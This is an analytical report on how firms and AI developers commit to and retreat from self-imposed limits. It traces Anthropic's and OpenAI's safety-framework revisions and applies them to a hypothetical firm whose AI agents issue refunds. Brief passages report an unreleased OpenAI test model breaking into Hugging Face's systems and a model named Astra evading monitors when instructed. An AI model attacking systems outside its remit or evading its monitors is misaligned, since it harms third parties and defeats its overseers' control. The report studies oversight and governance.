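Kenyan dairy farmers are some of the closest to firms among the people studied in this research. According to Schilbach, Casaburi and Macchiavello found that the vast majority of the farmers in their sample would accept a 15% lower price for their milk in exchange for less frequent payment. Delayed payment can work as a savings account that the farmer can't withdraw from early, and the farmers were willing to give up business income for it. But farmers live with the consequences of their own decisions, which is rarely true of managers.

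Larger organisations make decisions in groups, and a group can be time-inconsistent even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv studied such choices in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Differences in patience alone can produce this inconsistency. Suppose two directors of the refund firm consider hiring an outside auditor next year, at a cost of $10,000, to prevent $13,500 of fraud the year after. One director values money in each year at 0.9 times its value in the year before, and the other, who expects to leave soon, at 0.5 times. They settle disagreements by adding up how much each stands to gain or lose.

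| Value of the audit to | When planning, a year ahead | When the bill arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient director** | +$1,935 | +$2,150 |
| **Impatient director** | −$1,625 | −$3,250 |
| **Both together** | +$310 | −$1,100 |

The patient director always favours the audit, and the impatient one always opposes it. But the impatient director cares half as much about a cost a year away as about one due now. When the audit comes due, that director's objection doubles, while the patient director's support grows by only a ninth. The board therefore approves the audit one year and cancels it the next, with no new information. Strotz identified this pattern, which arises here because the average of two constant discount rates is not itself constant.

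The reversal depends on the directors adding up their interests afresh each year. It would disappear if they kept the weights they had used when planning, or if the patient director had the final say. A firm could therefore have a use for commitment even if all its managers were perfectly consistent. Its members may also find ways around a commitment. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) presents a model in which people lock up their savings to protect themselves from temptation, then elect governments that undo the lock by borrowing on their behalf. They then rearrange their savings, which creates demand for still more borrowing. A board that answers to the people it has bound could face similar pressure.

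Employers routinely impose the kind of constraint that few people buy for themselves. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson points to deadlines, progress reports and compulsory working hours, which make people more productive but never appear in job advertisements. He could think of only a few pure commitment products on sale, such as software that blocks websites and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand.

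His explanation is that people choose employers by results. In his model, a worker who exerts effort e incurs disutility of e²/2 now and receives a reward of e later. With a β of 0.7, the worker plans an effort of 1 but exerts only 0.7 when it is time to work. Strict rules that keep effort at 1 raise the worker's net benefit from 0.455 to 0.5. A naive worker would see no point in the rules. But if the worker chooses an employer by asking its staff how satisfied they are, the strict employer does better and has an incentive not to reveal how it achieves that satisfaction.

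Something similar could happen with AI agents. A small retailer that would never ask for strict review might still pick an agent service that has it built in, because its customers report fewer losses. But two of Laibson's conditions may fail here. Ratings reflect what customers have already experienced, so they leave out harm that takes years to appear and can easily leave out rare but disastrous agent failures. The constraint also has to hold for a while after the choice. Laibson's workers can't change jobs in the middle of a hard afternoon, but a programmer who tires of permission prompts can often turn them off at once.

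### What carries over to a firm

None of these experiments offered managers a contract that would bind their company. Kaur and colleagues worked inside a firm, but their contracts bound its workers. The experiments can therefore only suggest what to expect from firms. Direct evidence that firms seek to bind themselves would have to come from elsewhere, such as the terms they accept from lenders and insurers.

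The cost of setting up a contract, which strongly discourages Laibson's procrastinator, should matter far less to a firm. If the refund manager would otherwise skip every review, the firm loses $2 on each of 100 refunds a day, so a $5,000 legal bill would pay for itself in 25 days. Firms also already have lawyers and boards, whereas most of the smokers needed a collector to come to their door. The loss of flexibility matters no less to a large firm, because a firm with ten times as many refunds also loses ten times as much when a rigid rule stops it from responding to an emergency.

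Savers pay for their own breaches, and the rickshaw drivers gave up their own money, but a firm pays the penalty for a promise its manager made. A manager who signs a three-year promise and leaves after one year can take credit for it while a successor deals with the consequences. John's savers chose penalties that were too weak for them. A departing manager might just as easily agree to a penalty that is too harsh, or to a rule that no longer suits the agent by the third year.

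Firms may also sign because a public promise can win customers, a motive the researchers removed from most of these experiments. Suppose a promise to keep strict review brings the refund firm $30,000 a quarter in extra business and carries a penalty of $10,000. The firm could sign, double its reviewers' caseloads to save $45,000, pay the penalty, and be $65,000 better off until its customers noticed. Laibson's puzzle about missing demand is therefore a poor guide to how many firms will sign. Most of them plausibly would, and corporate pledges that later lapse are fairly common.

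If a gym member's signature is poor evidence of wanting to be bound, a firm's is worse. The size of the penalty is better evidence, as long as somebody compares it with what the firm would gain from a breach. It also matters who receives the money. Laibson notes that gyms and credit-card companies sell contracts that exploit their customers' naivety, and an auditor who kept the penalties would similarly profit when clients broke their promises. The Philippine experiments avoided this by giving the money to charity.

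Gym members were willing to pay for a reward per visit, which suggests another approach. The refund firm's owners could pay the manager a small bonus for each review, on the day it is done, and use planted tests to check that the reviewers are attentive. A daily penalty of $50 would not deter a manager who gains $160 by skipping the reviews. A bonus that is too small still helps, since $1 a review raises the cost at which the manager starts skipping from $8.40 to $9.40.

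## How organisations get out of their own rules

A firm that regrets a promise can get out of it without openly breaking it. It can keep the limit but change how it measures compliance, or stop mentioning the promise. It can also announce that it has changed its mind, or persuade whoever enforces the promise to waive it.

### Redefinition

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was building a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the office had limits on five measures of risk and broke all of them. From January to April it breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times.

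One of the five measures was value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. In January the unit exceeded its limit of $95 million, and for four days it pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers, including the chief executive, knew about the breach. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model that the unit had developed. This ended the breach by lowering the unit's estimated value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the unit had not reduced its positions.

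Staff supported the change because they thought the old model overstated the risk, and a bank should be free to improve its measurements. But the new model ran on manually updated spreadsheets and contained errors. Another measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, which the unit at first dismissed as "garbage". In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised its figure for the unit's average first-quarter value at risk from $67 million to $129 million.

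The bank could have kept the breach visible by lowering the limit in proportion when it changed the model. The new model gave half the old reading for the same positions, so the $95 million limit would have become $47.5 million, and the unit would still have been 39% over it. A conversion based on one day's readings is crude, but with it the bank would have had to decide separately whether the new model was better and whether the unit should take more risk.

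A firm with AI agents can get out of its review rule in the same way, by replacing the model that scores the agents' actions. Suppose the refund firm reviews every refund with a risk score above 70, which is 100 a day, and after a software update only 12 a day score that high. A clause could require the firm to run both models on the same refunds for a quarter and set the new threshold at the score that still selects 100 a day. If the new model ranks refunds better, reviewers will catch more bad ones for the same effort. To review fewer than 100 a day, the firm would have to go through the normal process for loosening the rule.

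Other redefinitions don't need a new model. The manager can move a type of action, such as changing a customer's bank details, onto the low-risk list, or let the agent split large refunds into small ones. The firm can also count an automated check as a review. At the software company that doubled its developers' output, a figure that combined human and automated reviews would have hidden the decline in human review.

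To prevent this, the promise should include a fixed list of high-risk actions and require the firm to total all payments to the same customer over 30 days and to report figures for human and automated review separately. An auditor can then apply January's definitions to the current month's log and count how many more actions would have gone to a person.

### Silent lapse

JPMorgan's limits at least stayed in force on paper, whereas many corporate promises disappear without the company reporting whether it kept them. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies that had set a target for cutting emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (60.8%) met the target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (30.7%) never disclosed the outcome.

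Some of the 320 had moved on to a more ambitious target. Finnair promised in 2017 to cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline left that target out of its financial statements when 2020 came. By then it had set two others, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, but new targets don't show whether a company met the old one.

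Jiang and colleagues could use the companies' own data to work out the results for vanished targets that set a total amount of emissions, and 63.2% of those companies would have missed. If the same was true of all 320 companies whose targets vanished, the share of companies that missed their targets was about 28%, not 8.5%. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

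The companies lost little by missing their targets. The press covered three of the 88 missed targets and none of those that disappeared. Share prices and the companies' environmental ratings did not fall significantly when the results came out, even though the ratings had improved when the companies announced the targets.

All three companies whose failures reached the press had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did roughly 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the coverage. Two cases can't establish what caused this, but they fit the researchers' worry that outsiders punish companies for being candid.

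More pressure may also lead companies to drop their targets silently. In countries that require environmental disclosure, 34% of the companies did so, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately.

The refund firm could stop publishing its catch rate after a bad quarter, or replace its agent and never extend the review rule to the new one. The promise should therefore cover any system that takes over the agent's work. An auditor should publish the results on a fixed date, and a missing result should count as a failure. Jiang and colleagues also recommend fixed announcement dates for emissions results, and monitors who track targets that disappear.

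Suppose admitting a failure costs the firm $50,000 in lost business, and outsiders notice a missing result only one time in ten. The penalty for silence would have to exceed $500,000 for honesty to be cheaper. If results are due on a fixed date, almost everyone who cares will notice a missing one, so a penalty slightly above $50,000 is enough.

### Open revision

In 2022 Air New Zealand pledged to cut its emissions per unit of flying by 28.9% from 2019 levels by 2030. ABC News' *Air New Zealand scraps its 2030 carbon emissions target* put the planned fall in total emissions at 16.3%. In July 2024 the airline announced that it was withdrawing the target with immediate effect. In *Air NZ withdraws from Science Based Targets initiative* (2024), it blamed the supply of new aircraft, the cost and scarcity of alternative fuels, and a lack of policy support, most of which it could not control.

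These reasons aren't equally convincing. The chief executive said that possible delays in replacing the fleet had become apparent in recent months, and outsiders can check that against manufacturers' delivery dates. The airline said only that the other conditions "remain challenging", which suggests that it already knew about them when it made the pledge. Its dependence on fuel suppliers and governments wasn't new either.

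The following May, Air New Zealand (2025) replaced the target with "guidance", a forecast that it will update every year. The airline expected net emissions from jet fuel to fall by 20–25% by 2030. It can't break this forecast, because if emissions turn out higher, it will just change the next one. A forecast may still be more informative than a fixed target that nobody expects the airline to meet. The new figure also allows for carbon credits and doesn't adjust for how much the airline flies, so it is hard to compare with the old 28.9% target.

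Meta wants to change course because of growth it chose, whereas Air New Zealand did not choose to wait for its aircraft. In November 2026 Meta said it would reconsider the timing of its 2030 net-zero goal, after its emissions grew 45% in a year (BusinessGreen, *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal*, 2026). *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) explains that the company's AI business had grown faster than it assumed when it made its pledges. A refund firm that expanded into five new countries and then found it had too many refunds to review would be in Meta's position.

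Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reports that 83% of the companies with emissions targets in a Harvard database revised them before the target year. The figure covers revisions in either direction, so some of these companies may have tightened their targets.

Some rules should also be dropped. If an automated check stops more bad refunds than the reviewers do, keeping the reviewers costs the refund firm money and makes its customers no safer. A firm that can never admit a rule was mistaken will either keep wasting money or look for a less visible way to get out of the rule. AI developers have also revised their safety policies, and the reasons they gave varied in quality.

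A written record of reasons helps outsiders judge a revision. The refund firm should state in January what evidence would justify a looser rule. When it changes the rule, it should publish what it has learned since January, how much money the change will save, and the test results with the reviewers' caseloads at the time. It should also keep reporting the old measure for another year so that others can check the firm's predictions.

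A single revision may still be impossible to judge, but a series is easier. If new evidence were equally likely to favour stricter and looser review, the chance of eight revisions in a row all loosening it would be 1 in 256. Some loosening is reasonable because agents do improve. But if a firm always finds its new evidence just before the budget is due, that evidence probably isn't the real reason for the revisions.

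The refund firm's 90-day notice period would slow this exit down, but the notice must also apply to changes in the notice period itself. Otherwise the manager could shorten it to one day on Monday and raise the review threshold on Tuesday.

### Renegotiation

A contract stops the firm from revising its promise on its own, but the other party will often gladly agree to a change. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who schedules a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier if she cancelled the test, so pupils who expect her to cancel won't study.

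An auditor who inspects a sample of the refund firm's approvals after each quarter is in much the same position as the teacher. The reviewers have already done their work, carefully or not, so cancelling the inspection would save the firm and the auditor some trouble. Reviewers who expect the inspection to be cancelled have less reason to be careful. Frequent inspections during the quarter would help, as would paying the auditor only for inspections carried out.

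New information can have the same effect as work already done. In Dewatripont and Maskin's main model, an insured firm's early decisions reveal how profitable it is. The insurer and the firm then both want to drop costly terms meant to stop firms from exaggerating their difficulties. Similarly, an insurer might offer cheap cover to firms that accept strict review, expecting only careful firms to sign. Once a firm has signed, both sides may decide that it is careful and doesn't need the reviews. If careless firms expect the reviews to be waived, they will sign too.

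Present bias can also lead a manager to buy a waiver for more than it saves the firm. Suppose the refund firm's insurer pays for any bad refunds that get through. Ending the reviews would save the firm $90,000 a quarter in staff time and cost the insurer $108,000 in extra claims, so the insurer offers to waive the review requirement for $110,000. A manager who has to pay that today will refuse. But if the insurer adds it to next year's premium, a manager who gives later costs only 70% of the weight of immediate ones (β = 0.7) treats it as $77,000 and accepts, and the firm loses $20,000. A clause requiring immediate payment for any waiver would prevent this deal.

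An insurance contract that requires review wouldn't protect people outside the contract, because the firm and its insurer can agree to waive the requirement. Suppose review of a payroll agent costs the firm $90,000 a quarter and prevents $30,000 of insurance claims and $200,000 of harm to employees whose wages arrive late. The firm and its insurer both gain if the firm pays between $30,000 and $90,000 for a waiver, and the employees bear most of the resulting losses. Lenders can likewise waive the terms of a loan without consulting others those terms protect.

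Renegotiation also weakens promises meant to influence a rival. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that contracts with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract might promise such high severance pay that the firm would rather keep producing than lay anyone off. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both gain by rewriting the contract. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor can predict this and the contract won't deter it. Private information can make renegotiation harder and so preserve some of the deterrent. A refund firm could run into the same problem if it relied on an insurance contract to convince its rival that it would stay strict.

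The parties to a contract can promise an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate, but they can also buy the outsider off, which is the same flaw as in the bet in Schelling's house example. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that a reputation for being incorruptible has a market value. An auditor with many clients has more to lose from selling one waiver than an auditor that gets most of its income from the refund firm.

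Another remedy is to divide up the power to waive a rule. In an example from banking, a bad project needs $1 now and $1 later, and returns $1.50 at the end. No lender who knew this would fund it. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50, so the lender pays, and bad borrowers can count on being rescued. If the first lender has no money left, the borrower has to persuade a second one who knows less about the project, which makes a rescue less likely. But it also becomes harder to get money for projects that are slow but worthwhile.

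A theoretical design by Attar, of the Toulouse School of Economics, needs no outside enforcer. It gives one party information that the party can use to punish the other for proposing new terms. Existing smart-contract software could implement the design, but adapting it to refund reviews would be hard because software can't directly observe whether a reviewer was paying attention.

The refund firm could more easily require both its insurer and a committee of customers to approve any waiver. A payroll firm could give the second vote to representatives of the employees it pays. Requiring two approvals would also slow good changes, so neither party should be able to block a replacement check that has passed the outside tests.

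## What happened to AI developers' self-imposed limits

Some AI developers have made public promises similar to those of the imaginary refund firm. These promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models. Decisions under these policies concern whole models rather than single refunds, so they are an imperfect guide to firms that only use agents, but they are the nearest available test of what companies do when a promise to restrain their own AI becomes hard to keep. Anthropic removed the central promise of its framework before keeping it ever required the company to stop work. OpenAI reached the point where its framework called for a halt, and it stopped part of its work for a few weeks.

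### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company listed dangerous capabilities and the protections each one required, then tested its models as they improved. If a model acquired a capability before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were.

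The 2023 policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any developer that put the world at serious risk by passing a dangerous threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total danger, but it would have to acknowledge that danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The change made the exception much easier to invoke, since a careless competitor is much more likely than a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

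Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 (2026) and on the wording of the versions.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| **2.0**, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; fewer fixed test methods | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| **2.1**, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
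| **2.2**, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | |
| **3.0**, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to stop | Regular risk reports, some with outside review |
| **3.1**, April 2026 | | A statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
| **3.2**, April 2026 | | Outside review on request from a trust that helps oversee the company |
| **3.3**, May 2026 | One weapons threshold requires a model to replace a leading specialist, not just give significant help | The same threshold covers weapons as deadly as COVID-19, not only far deadlier ones |
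| **3.4**, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Anthropic tightened some terms and loosened others, which looks less suspicious than eight loosenings in a row would. Some of the looser terms also have good reasons behind them. For instance, Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. But of the five stricter terms from version 3.0 onwards, three concern what the company reports or who reviews it, and the one about pausing doesn't require Anthropic to pause. The largest loosening concerns what it must do before it trains or releases a model.

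The May 2025 change is a small example of a company adjusting a standard shortly before meeting it. The standard was meant to protect models against theft, and had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic decided how strict the standard should be eight days before first putting it into effect.

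### Why Anthropic removed the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards are now recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic publishes its own goals and grades itself on them, but says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. It still promises to delay its models in a few situations that depend on its rivals.

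Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

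In Strotz's terms, Anthropic expected it would not want to keep its promise when the time came, so it retreated to a plan it would follow. That is more honest than leaving the promise in place and breaking it later. But the company may not have learned anything new. Its 2024 escape clause already covered reckless rivals, so it had foreseen them, though it may since have come to think them more likely.

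The change was also easy to make. Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. The refund firm's rule would require 90 days' notice.

### A threshold that was hard to define

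Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July 2026 the company had revised the definition twice. The current threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the overall pace of progress (two years' progress in one), with automation as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely to follow. If models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growing about 81-fold in a year.

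The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose AI progress used to run at 100 units a year and would now have slowed to 40, but AI tools keep it at 100. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without the tools, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little sign of that. The argument is coherent, but this is also the kind of redefinition JPMorgan made when it changed its risk model, and an outsider would want to see the results under both definitions.

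METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data when it reviewed the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

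Five days after that review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place for a threshold of this kind. Under version 3.4, its firmest new duties are to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report and to keep the promises that depend on rivals.

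### What Anthropic had committed to

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day that version was released (Karnofsky, 2026). One of his arguments is that rigid promises distort risk assessment. If a finding of danger automatically stops a company's most important project, everyone involved has a reason not to find danger. The company may spend its effort arguing that a model falls just short of the threshold instead of working out what the model could do. People can be more candid about danger if finding it doesn't automatically stop the project.

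The events of November 2026 give this some support. Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on a forecast, a decision that would have been much harder if the declaration had automatically stopped development. But METR's doubts about the July models suggest that a company can be slow to declare a threshold crossed even when doing so has few consequences.

Karnofsky also argues that a unilateral pause would give ground to less careful developers. The logic is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma between the refund firms. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the danger is high enough, a developer gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will. Nobody has measured whether the danger in the AI industry is that high.

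He also argues that the policy was useful without being ironclad, because it made people at Anthropic do safety work they might otherwise have postponed. A published goal could have a similar effect. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who took part in its reward programme for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. But the company set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require giving up a product launch. A goal that conflicted with a launch would better test whether soft commitments are enough.

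One objection is that Anthropic called its policy a public commitment in the document itself, so readers could reasonably believe the company was bound by it. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens.

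Both sides are right about the text, which contained both the promise and the warning. Part of their disagreement is factual, over whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer and how clearly Anthropic explained the warning to people who relied on the promise. The rest is about what a commitment is. Karnofsky treats it as a serious plan that a company may openly revise when its reasons change, while the critics think a promise was never a commitment if the company can withdraw it once keeping it looks too burdensome.

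By the tests at the start of this report, the 2023 promise was a soft commitment. Outsiders could observe some of Anthropic's conduct, but none could enforce the policy, and changing it carried no fixed penalty. Even a soft promise can lead people to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He says he asked them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies would copy the practice. An employee who took the job because of the pause promise could not easily undo that choice in February 2026.

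There is little evidence that the retreat hurt Anthropic financially. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public statement against the company's conduct. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the statement as declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The day after the statement was published, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. The statement concerned much more than one policy, and investors may have expected the revision to raise profits, but in either case critics could not make the revision costly enough to matter to investors.

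### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each type of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical models would require. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

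In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's evaluations suggested that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI described its response in four posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026).

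| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **After the Hugging Face breach** | Stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
| **For two weeks after the breach** | Paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for its latest models intended for release |
| **August 7** | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls |
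| **August 18** | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued |
| **August 28** | Restarted the large run |
| **September 1** | Rated Astra Critical |
| **September 3** | Released Astra |

OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety. If OpenAI had regarded its framework as mere publicity, it would probably have found a reason to rate Astra as High.

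But OpenAI stopped less work than the rule required, since some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule required a halt only until it had specified the right standards, and that work meeting those standards could proceed. But OpenAI said on August 18 that it had spent the previous weeks defining its stronger requirements and had only started to implement them. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until it had finished defining them.

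It is also uncertain how much of the pause was due to the rule. Fortune links the pause to the framework's promise, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. But in its September post, OpenAI describes the two-week training pause as a step it took after the breach to secure its systems. If so, the breach led to the pause, and the Critical rating explains only the later restrictions on Astra. The distinction matters because a firm may cross a threshold without a breach first prompting it to pause.

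OpenAI then decided for itself when it had done enough. It had not set the conditions for restarting in 2025, so it had to set them while its most valuable model was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework itself, now that its models were reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after that report.

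The safeguards improved. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation based on the breach, the predecessor tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try, and OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its protections. Outsiders have no earlier standard for judging whether these results were good enough.

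### Anthropic's voluntary delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

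Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This fits Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without being bound. It also weakens the claim that pausing alone is always too expensive, at least for a short pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but a one-day movement in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

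However, a voluntary delay isn't a commitment. Anthropic chose the delay's length and can end it at any time. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will itself decide whether it is satisfied. Rivals and customers learned that Anthropic was willing to wait in November 2026, but they still know little about what it would do if a competitor were a month ahead.

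Amodei's essay also gives a rough idea of how much longer a company will wait if its rivals must wait too. He proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first step, so the company might accept a longer one even if its rivals don't.

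### Clauses that measure risk against rivals

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in any of its announcements about Astra.

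Anthropic's current policy handles the same problem mainly through disclosure. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers already impose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

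Such clauses assume that extra safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can use another company's model. But this reasoning can justify too much. Suppose five similar developers each contribute a fifth of a serious risk. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave 80% of the risk in place, but if all five accept that argument, all of it remains.

OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the other developer limits this problem. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, a company at 9 whose rival releases a dangerous model at 5 could drop to 6, but the rival could not use that 6 as an excuse to go lower. Two careful companies therefore can't keep giving each other grounds to weaken their safeguards. But if a third developer enters at 2, the first could drop to 3. The least careful developer ends up setting the standard, and the clause doesn't require the others to raise their safeguards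 again if that developer improves or goes out of business.

Firms that use agents have a much weaker case for this kind of clause. When a payroll agent fails to pay someone, that person goes without wages they would otherwise have received, however carelessly other payroll firms treat their own clients. A payroll firm can still argue that strict review will lose it customers, but that is an argument about its profits, and the firm should say so in any clause based on it. An exception that applies when a rival stops reviewing would then have to be based on measured losses of business.

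### What is different for firms that use agents

Anthropic keeps its old policies online with the changes marked, and journalists, rival companies and former employees read them. Outsiders could therefore find a narrowed security standard in a document about hypothetical thefts. Few people would notice if a retailer raised its threshold for reviewing an AI agent's decisions from $200 to $2,000. If developers loosened their promises under this much attention, a deployer's promise is likely to be weaker still unless someone is assigned to check it.

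Deployers also can't count on a single alarming event to make them stop. OpenAI had a public break-in and a model that could attack hardened systems, but the refund firm might lose an extra $2,000 one week and $2,500 the next, spread over thousands of customers, none of whom loses enough to complain. Neither week would lead a manager to call a meeting. The firm would need a regular test with a fixed pass mark to prompt a decision about a slow decline.

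In other ways, a deployer's promise should be easier to keep. Anthropic struggled to define the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI research, and it will have few chances to test its definition. A $200 refund needs no such interpretation, and a firm that handles a thousand refunds a day can estimate its catch rate every quarter. Anthropic's main reason for replacing fixed requirements with judgement therefore applies much less to refunds. Stopping is also easier. If the firm doubts a new version of its agent, it can send more cases to reviewers or go back to the old version, whereas OpenAI had to hold up its largest training run.

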